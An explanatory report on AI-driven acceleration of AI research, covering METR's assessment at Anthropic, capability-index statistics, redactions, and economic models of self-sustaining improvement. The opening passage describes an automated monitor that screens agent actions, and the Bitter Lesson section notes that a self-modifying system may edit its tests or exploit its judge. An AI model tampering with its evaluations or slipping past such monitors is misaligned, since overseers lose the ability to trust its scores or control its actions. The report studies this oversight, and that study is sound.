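The GovAI proposal also covers whether human oversight keeps up with automated research, and Anthropic's September post includes some data on this. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached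 a person. A low blocking rate is reassuring only if the monitor catches most dangerous actions. To measure that, Anthropic would have to plant known violations and report how many the monitor missed.

Because some of this information would help competitors, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests giving the most sensitive measures only to selected parties, such as governments or outside auditors. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access to internal data. Even with such access, the public may not be able to check the findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

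The laboratories' figures omit the third item on RAND's list, which would reveal the most about recursive self-improvement. Tom's Hardware made the same criticism of Anthropic's June post, which doesn't separate the gains due to AI from those due to more computing power, more data and human research. A laboratory could start by recording who or what proposed each change to its training method, then retraining smaller models without the AI-proposed changes to see how much performance they lose. This would still overstate AI's contribution if people would soon have found the same changes themselves, because a change that a researcher would have found a week later saves only a week, however much it improves the model.

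## How fast capability is rising: METR's investigation at Anthropic

In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, which records of who did the research don't show. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did in 2024 and most of 2025, and that AI is now probably the main reason for the speedup. Outsiders can follow the estimate of the pace fairly well, but the attribution to AI depends much more on METR's judgement.

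### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. Thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data it received, which included:

- benchmark results for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them;
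- the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL);
- training compute in each area, headcount, and records that credit progress to particular staff;
- internal surveys of uplift, counts of merged code, and spending on AI agents over time;
- internal documents on research contributions that AI made autonomously.

Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive and ruled some topics out of the interviews. METR didn't test the unreleased models, so the scores for those models are Anthropic's own. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the models.

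METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. Midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, so the assessment doesn't cover that question.

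Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say which findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and published what remained after redaction.

### How many benchmarks become one scale

A single benchmark can't track several years of progress, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. A capability index gets around this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the models together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the method for an index of mathematical ability. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

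$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the recorded answers. With $a_j=1$, an easy and a hard question would behave like this:

| Model's ability | Easy question (difficulty 0) | Hard question (difficulty 4) |
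|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

Ability rises by the same amount in every row. The easy question clearly shows the first increase but almost none of the later ones, which show up on the hard question. Models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if enough other models took both tests. Epoch AI then rescaled its scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, to make them comparable with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

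The equal steps come from the formula as well as the data. If an analyst assumed that the hard questions were more widely spaced in difficulty, the models would keep the same order, but the later ones would be further apart, and steady progress could look like acceleration. This assumption therefore affects claims that progress has sped up, but not claims that one model is better than another.

### Estimating a change of slope

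The simplest way to measure acceleration is to fit a line that may bend once, at a chosen date $t_0$:

$$y=\alpha+\beta t+(\rho-1)\,\beta\,\max(0,\,t-t_0).$$

Before $t_0$ the index $y$ rises by $\beta$ points a year, and afterwards by $\rho\beta$. If it used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, then $\rho$ is 1.9. METR used Anthropic's version of the index (AECI) and a break in October 2025. These are its main results, along with an earlier figure that Anthropic published in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5:

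| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

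The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows only for errors in each model's score, not for the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1x, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9x. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

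The ratio is also sensitive to the old slope. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the example above, if a normal year brought 12 points rather than 10, the same 19 points would be a 1.6x acceleration.

The 1.4x estimate raises a similar doubt. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4x and 1.9x. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier figures were too low, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration is probably just a correction of them.

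### What the unreleased models add

A sudden jump can look like a steeper slope. If the index jumped by 9 points in one release and otherwise kept rising by 10 points a year, it would be 19 points higher after a year, the same as if it had risen steadily by 19 points a year. Distinguishing the two requires scores from models released well after the jump. Those scores would keep moving further above the old trend if the slope had changed, and would stay a fixed distance above it if not.

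METR had internal models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October. Thezvi writes that the released models alone could support the view that there was a single step at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the internal models make this view untenable. That is a little too strong, since Brinsa reports only that METR found a lasting change more plausible once it included the internal models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says these models are also why METR's estimate is higher than the system card's 1.7x.

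METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could first use them. Dating released models the same way matters. If older models were dated by their public launch and the newest ones by their earlier internal release, the time between them would shrink and growth would look faster than it was.

Points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope, so these few models strongly affect the estimate. They are also the models that outsiders cannot test.

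METR's overall judgement of about 2x draws on evidence beyond the index, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The team had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in compute. That it changed its mind is mild evidence for the result. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where answers can be graded by a computer or against a rubric.

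### What public data show

In April 2026, Epoch AI had looked for acceleration in public data on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. It also tried several ways of choosing which AI models to include, partly because frequent releases can look like faster progress even when progress hasn't sped up.

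Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This may be because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't targeted in their recent RL training, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

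This acceleration began with the reasoning models of 2024, before the one METR found and within METR's baseline period. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, the baseline averages a slow stretch and a faster one, and the recent pace would look less exceptional compared with the faster stretch alone. Epoch AI's result also shows that a change in training methods can double or triple the rate of progress, so a doubling alone is poor evidence that AI is doing the research.

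Time horizons can't settle the matter either. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. Early in 2026 METR added longer tasks to the suite, removed flawed ones, and found much faster growth. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts the new pace at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. On a logarithmic scale the new line is nearly twice as steep as the old one, which resembles the AECI result, but METR had already suspected a speed-up in 2024.

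Time horizons are least useful for the period that matters here. A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so measuring it requires enough tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the horizons of most later models are above that limit.

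### The case that AI is the cause

Training compute could also explain the steeper slope, but only if it had grown faster since October 2025, because the old slope already includes the earlier growth. METR examined Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

Other explanations are still possible. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. People could also have found better training methods without much help from AI, as they did with reasoning models.

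Some interviews describe how AI might produce the gain. In Brinsa's account, a researcher said coding an idea used to take a day or two, so people left some experiments undone. With AI's help, they now test far more ideas. This mechanism is plausible, but an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait a week for a training run. Researchers also said AI mostly assists them. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff saw "signs of life".

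The most dramatic figure, which is also the weakest evidence, comes from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji reactions. On average, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had put the gain from Mythos 5 at about half that. METR gave these answers very little weight because people put little effort into them and because an individual's output doesn't measure how fast the company progresses. Under Greenblatt's rough formula, which Kwa used to convert researcher uplift into research speed, a true uplift of 12x would speed up research by only about 3.9x, which is still above the top of METR's range.

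METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Without the growth in AI's help, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so that growth has multiplied its speed by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. AI's factor would be about 1.2 if the overall acceleration were only 1.3x, and about 2.1 if it were 3x. The 80% figure does not come from an experiment, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up to credit to AI.

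The timing makes it harder to tell how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since. If the pace has stayed near 1.9 times the old rate all year, the other causes must have weakened as AI's contribution grew. If the other causes haven't weakened, the pace must have risen during the year. A single slope for the whole year can't distinguish between these possibilities, but METR did see evidence that some growth rates had recently increased further, which would fit the second.

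A better test would compare areas of research. If AI is the cause, progress should have sped up most in the areas where researchers rely on it most, and later in areas that adopted it later. METR had data on several areas, including pretraining and RL, but Bot Mutiny notes that the published assessment doesn't break down acceleration or attribution by training stage.

### What the redactions prevent readers from checking

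Readers can check some of the argument. Anyone can test the released models, and Epoch AI's index provides an outside comparison. METR's published range of results shows the effect of assuming a different spread of difficulty.

They can't check the unreleased models' scores, on which the evidence for a lasting change partly depends, or the compute records that rule out the main alternative explanation. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's table of material that it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress could be especially informative, because they might show training gains that benchmarks miss, or higher benchmark scores without a matching gain in efficiency.

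METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. A different team with the same documents might have arrived at 1.4x or 3x, which makes the missing evidence matter more. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Thezvi infers that the evidence Anthropic redacted makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true for some of METR's conclusions, such as its failure to find any bottleneck that would stop progress within a year. It is doubtful for the pace of progress. METR judges the pace to be about 2x from all the evidence and estimates 1.9x from the benchmarks alone, so the redacted evidence doesn't seem to have changed the central figure much.

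Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argues that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give competitors a roadmap, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision but says it is still weighing the pros and cons.

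His safety argument is reasonable for a description of a new training method, but weaker for a summary such as the share of the acceleration in each area, which would reveal much less about how to copy it. A second evaluator could also examine the same evidence privately. If the two evaluators disagreed, readers would learn how much the result depends on judgement. Thezvi goes further and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

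### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, Anthropic seems to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic had put the speed-up of its research below twofold in both the April system card for Mythos Preview and the August risk report. Benzinga reported that the company was less confident in August than in April because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

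METR also read the private version of the August report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall speed-up above 2x plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97x acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

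In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But it thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. METR's 2x compares Anthropic's current pace with its pace in 2024 and 2025, and includes every cause. Anthropic's factor of 2 compares its current pace with what it would be without AI. By METR's 80% estimate, the increase in AI's help since the earlier period has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. But researchers were already using AI in that period. The total speed-up over working without AI is about 1.7x if AI made no difference then, and about 2x if it made researchers only 1.2 times as fast. Nobody has published a good estimate of that earlier effect at Anthropic.

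The standard of proof matters at least as much. An interval as wide as METR's, relative to its central estimate, would start to include 2x at a central estimate of about 1.4x, but would lie entirely above 2x only at about 2.5x. A company that waits for confidence will therefore declare the threshold crossed much later than one that acts on a serious possibility. Acting on a serious possibility makes more sense for an early warning, and by that standard METR's figures are already high enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

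McCandlish has said that Anthropic's promised analysis will cover where the company stands against its policy. To resolve the dispute, Anthropic would have to specify which pace it uses as the baseline and how much AI was already contributing to that pace.

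## Whether the loop sustains itself: models of feedback strength

A laboratory can double its pace of progress without starting a loop that sustains itself. If the doubling comes from a coding agent that speeds up every experiment by the same amount, the pace will stay at the new level. If it comes from models that each speed up research more than their predecessor did, the pace will keep rising. Benchmark scores could look the same in both cases for a while, and METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is consistent with either.

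Telling them apart would require both to stop hiring and adding chips. If progress still accelerated, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) would call it self-sustaining acceleration. No leading laboratory is likely to try this, so economists instead estimate how strongly one gain leads to the next.

### How r sets the pace

In the basic model, research effort raises software efficiency, so the same capability needs less computing power. More efficient software then increases research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. But each efficiency gain makes the next one harder to find.

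Feedback strength, $r$, covers the first two parts. To double its efficiency, a laboratory has to multiply its cumulative research effort by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort available per month. The next doubling then takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

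times as long as the last. At $r=1.2$, it needs 1.78 times the effort from twice the workforce, so it takes about 0.89 times as long. At $r=0.7$, it needs 2.69 times the effort and takes about 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go as follows:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 20 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
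| Tenth doubling | 87 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| All ten | 27 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |

Below the threshold of $r=1$, each doubling takes longer than the last, which the LessWrong post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* calls a "software fizzle". The outcomes are far apart after ten doublings but only about three months apart after two, so it is easy to misread early data.

Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of AI research and concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. That makes a self-sustaining loop less likely. But at $r=1.2$, progress accelerates even though ideas get harder to find at every step, because the AI workforce grows faster than the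 difficulty.

The calculation assumes no penalty for parallel work, although twice as many researchers usually produce less than twice as much because they duplicate each other's efforts. Economists often write the rate of improvement as

$$\dot A=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta},$$

where $A$ is efficiency, $R$ is research effort, $\delta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is below 1 if there is a penalty for parallel work, and $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Then $r=\lambda/\beta$, and the threshold is still 1. The penalty makes any change of pace more gradual. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $r=1.2$, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last.

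### Partial automation and scarce chips

With people still doing some of the research, a 1% gain in efficiency raises total research effort by less than 1%. If it raises effort by $s$%, each doubling takes $2^{1/r-s}$ times as long as the last, and the loop sustains itself only if

$$r\times s>1.$$

At $r=1.2$ and $s=0.5$, the product is 0.6 and each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the last. But $s$ could also be above 1, because better software can make each AI researcher more capable, and the basic model counts only the increase in their number.

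A limited supply of chips can keep $s$ low even after AI has replaced human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Greenblatt's rough formula gives research labour an exponent of 0.55. If AI researchers increased only in number, this would limit $s$ to about 0.55, and $r$ would have to exceed about 1.8 for the loop to sustain itself.

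That formula assumes that extra researchers can always make up for some of the missing chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If every useful idea needs a test of a certain size, $s$ falls towards zero as the number of researchers grows. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the paper's co-authors, had earlier used changes in the relative price of labour and experimental computing to estimate how well labour can replace computing, but their results were inconclusive.

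A shortage of chips for training could also stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic gains were larger at large scale, and give an extreme version in which capability is

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T,$$

where $T$ is training compute. If $T$ stays at 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and after that better algorithms add nothing. However, laboratories may have found methods suited to large training runs precisely because their training runs kept growing. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work on small ones.

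The stock of chips can grow, because better models bring in revenue that buys more. A company's progress could therefore accelerate even if $r\times s$ were below 1, though this would probably take longer. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, software has the shortest time lags of the feedback loops in AI development, and chip production has the longest because it requires new factories.

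### Estimating r from past growth

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, $r$ is one growth rate divided by the other. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which gives $r=\ln 3/\ln 3=1$, exactly on the threshold. This result depends on which estimate of efficiency they use. Their paper lists several others, and if effort tripled each year, they would imply these values:

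| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5x | 0.37 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5x | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, as used in the calibration | 3x | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5x | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10x | 2.1 |

If effort only doubled each year, every value of $r$ would be about 1.6 times as high. Estimates of annual staff growth at leading laboratories range from twofold to threefold, while total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

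More years of the same data might not narrow the range much. Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they usually calculate it as the improvement in capability that computing power doesn't explain. Any error in the computing figures therefore becomes an error in efficiency, and the public computing figures for models since 2024 are uncertain. Staff, chips, data and efficiency have also grown together, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, if better data caused some of the gains, an estimate based on staff and chips would wrongly include those gains in the effect of research effort, making $r$ too high.

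Dividing the growth rates also works only while they stay roughly constant, which they wouldn't in a self-sustaining loop. Some may already be changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so its research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. Even a good historical $r$ would come from research done mostly by people, and AI systems doing research might run out of ideas faster or more slowly than people did.

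### How far the loop is from the threshold

The other factor, $s$, depends on how much gains in software efficiency improve a model and how much a better model helps research. Cunningham and colleagues measure the first effect with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. When $r$ is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

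They then estimate how much each point has raised productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineering productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain compounds at about 9% per point, which puts the strength of the loop at 0.56.

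That figure is probably too high for the period as a whole. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and it refers to researchers' output, while total research effort also includes chips. Kwa's guess is 2.5x, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research effort by only about 1.65. That is roughly 3% per point, or a loop strength of 0.2, so the loop would have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself.

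The futurist Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in a September 2026 essay, arguing that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. To support his scepticism, he cites OpenAI's records of research tasks, in which its models succeeded without human intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that the models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, whereas his extrapolation from benchmarks gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

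The tasks in OpenAI's records differ from those in the benchmarks, as Naam acknowledges, so the exact ratio means little. The records are good evidence against full automation in the near future. But they don't measure the strength of the loop, because an agent that needs help every 15 minutes could still help its user work several times faster.

An average can also hide a recent change. If the value of a point rose steadily from zero to 17% over those 16 points, it would average about 9%, but the latest point's value would already be above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the value has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR, two of them call their calibration "very loose" and say its most uncertain part is the effect of better models on algorithmic progress.

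### AlphaEvolve: a gain on its way round the loop

AlphaEvolve, Google's coding agent, has produced a gain that feeds back into AI development. In 2025, Google reported that the agent had made an important kernel, a small program that runs on the chips, about 23% faster, and that this cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time.

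With the more generous figures above, the gain continues like this:

1. Training becomes about 1% more efficient.
2. If Google uses the saving to train longer, the next model gains about 0.065 ECI points.
3. At 9% a point, research effort rises by about 0.6%.
4. At $r=1$, that effort eventually raises efficiency by another 0.6%.
5. The next time round, the gain is about 0.3%.

Most of the shrinkage happens before the loop begins, because the kernel is a small part of training. After that, each gain is about 0.56 times the previous one. If the loop's strength were 1.1, the same 1% gain would grow each time. For comparison, when efficiency triples every year, a 1% gain takes a little over three days.

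Many small gains could still add up, but an agent may soon use up the easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early, then nearly stopped improving after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributions cost about $2,500 per 1% speed-up, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The estimate of the agents' returns comes from a single run. Some improvements also have a low ceiling, since a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. A new training method could affect the whole process, so AlphaEvolve's kernel doesn't show how large a future gain might be.

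### Delay and a hardening frontier

The calculations so far leave out how long a gain takes to go round the loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to a similar model. He defines a reproduction number,

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma},$$

where $a$ is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is above 1, gains grow from one cycle to the next.

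In Burtsev's basic model, more staff or chips speed up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$. A well-funded laboratory can therefore progress quickly even if its loop doesn't sustain itself, and a self-sustaining loop can start so slowly that it is hard to notice. For example, if $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 1.2 and a gain takes six months to return as a better research model, each cycle multiplies the gain by at most 1.2, so the gain takes at least 23 months to double.

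A strong loop can also weaken as progress gets harder. Burtsev's illustrative frontier has a hardness of $2/(1-x)$, where $x$ is progress from 0 to a limit of 1. With a realised gain $\chi a$ of 5, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 2.5 at the start, 1.25 halfway, and 0.5 at $x=0.8$. The loop stops sustaining itself when $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ falls to 1 at $x=0.6$, well before the limit. A major discovery could move the limit, so this kind of model can't show that the ceiling is permanent.

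A study of one laboratory can also miss part of the loop. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so the loop would sustain itself across the pair, though not in either laboratory alone.

### The time each cycle takes

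A growth equation with $r$ above 1 reaches infinity in a finite time. At $r=1.2$ in the table of doublings, infinitely many doublings would take about four and a half years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that real feedback loops are much less likely to behave this way because they run in separate cycles. Each cycle brings only a finite improvement, so unlimited growth by a fixed date would require infinitely many cycles before that date.

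Ord calls the length of a cycle its generation time. If training and testing a new model can never take less than a month, only about 55 cycles fit into those four and a half years, and 55 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. If each cycle instead took half as long as the one before, starting at two years, infinitely many cycles would fit into four years.

Growth that reaches infinity in finite time, which Ord calls singular growth, therefore requires the generation time to approach zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite, however large each cycle's improvement is. Software loops that only edit an agent's scaffold can take seconds, but Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

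The value of $r$ still matters, because progress can accelerate for a long time without becoming singular. Ord thinks it quite plausible that growth will accelerate as AI shortens the cycle, then settle at a much faster but steady rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and that capability will eventually level off. He also warns that progress doesn't have to be singular to be dangerous. A constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress at the human pace every year.

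Ord also thinks a measured $r$ can support a forecast but can't settle it. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the loop, and an estimate describes only what has already happened. Several estimates over time would be more informative, especially if laboratories also reported whether their generation times were still falling.

### What METR's findings change

All four analyses appeared before METR's report of 5 November 2026. Ord's came out on 28 August, Cunningham and colleagues' on 15 September, and Naam's and Burtsev's in September.

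METR's findings count most against Naam. According to the Noahpinion post, he argued partly that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. METR has since found a clear sign of this at Anthropic and a weaker one across all developers. Naam's argument about diminishing returns does not depend on the recent pace, so it still stands.

The findings also suggest that the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues may be out of date. In their model, capability depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute. If efficiency had been tripling each year while training compute grew 4.5-fold, efficiency would have to grow 31-fold a year for capability to improve 1.9 times as fast without faster growth in compute. That is about three times the old rate of efficiency growth on a logarithmic scale. A 31-fold gain is so large that some assumption may well be wrong, such as the assumption that Anthropic's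 index responds to efficiency as the ECI does. But if even part of the increase came from AI, recent models have probably added more to research than the 16-point average implies.

METR's result doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold, because Anthropic kept adding chips and METR did not observe what would happen with fixed inputs. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Its persistence is evidence against a temporary boost but doesn't rule out a lasting one, such as a coding agent that permanently makes research twice as fast.

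The best evidence for a strong loop is METR's finding, which CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports, that there is no convincing sign of a major bottleneck over the next year. If that is right, a shortage of experimental chips is probably not yet reducing $s$ much. Outsiders can't estimate $s$ from METR's evidence because it is redacted.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Compounding here roughly means that $r\times s$ is above 1 and will stay there. The threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Cotra describes as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI, doesn't test for compounding, because a loop that never sustains itself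 could meet it.

### What a laboratory would have to record

To estimate $r$, a laboratory would need two records covering the same years:

- **Efficiency:** the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability with each year's methods, at several model sizes. Without several sizes, a method that only helps large models could look like a general gain.
- **Research effort:** the number of researchers in each role, the computing used for experiments, and the computing used to run AI researchers, together with each one's share of spending. The spending shares show how much weight to give to growth in each input.

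To find out whether the loop sustains itself, it would also need evidence on the remaining links:

- **The value of a better model:** a trial that randomly gives some research teams the new model and others the previous one. This would measure the gain from one generation to the next, which a comparison with having no AI can't do.
- **The value of more chips:** how much faster teams progress with more researchers, more experimental computing, or both. Randomly assigning chips and staff would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could instead ask research managers what they would achieve with twice as much of each.
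- **Generation time:** how long an improvement takes to reach the model that researchers use, recorded separately for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

A laboratory would have to update all of these each generation, because the values could change as AI takes over different parts of the work. It could publish some of them as ratios to protect commercial secrets, but a ratio is hard to interpret without the starting value. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for internal coding could be from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and these would have very different effects on its research effort.

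## Scaling or white-box analysis: the arguments compared

Measuring feedback strength takes staff and chips that a laboratory could use for other things, including studying more closely how its systems work internally. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws on 70 years of AI research to argue for methods that use more computation.

### Sutton's four examples

Most computer chess researchers had tried to build an understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Twenty years later, Go programs that combined search with learning from self-play overtook those that used human knowledge of the game. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, methods that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Computer vision began with hand-designed features such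 as edges and later moved to networks that learn which features to look for.

Sutton attributes this to researchers working as if the available computation were constant. Building in human knowledge helps within a single project. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and the knowledge-based method plateaus, partly because its complications make the extra computation harder to use. He accepts that building in knowledge and relying on computation need not conflict, but adds that working on one leaves less time for the other.

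The essay hardly discusses measurement. Its examples didn't require it, because a chess program can't edit the result of the match. A self-modifying system, however, may be able to edit its tests or exploit its judge. When the economist Brad DeLong reposted the essay in 2025, he asked what range of problems its lesson applies to. One condition seems to be that the system can't tamper with its score.

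Choosing between scaling and white-box analysis therefore involves three questions: which yields more improvement, which measures improvement better, and which gives reason to trust a change that nobody has tested widely. Sutton's history is mainly evidence about the first.

### Which approach yields more improvement

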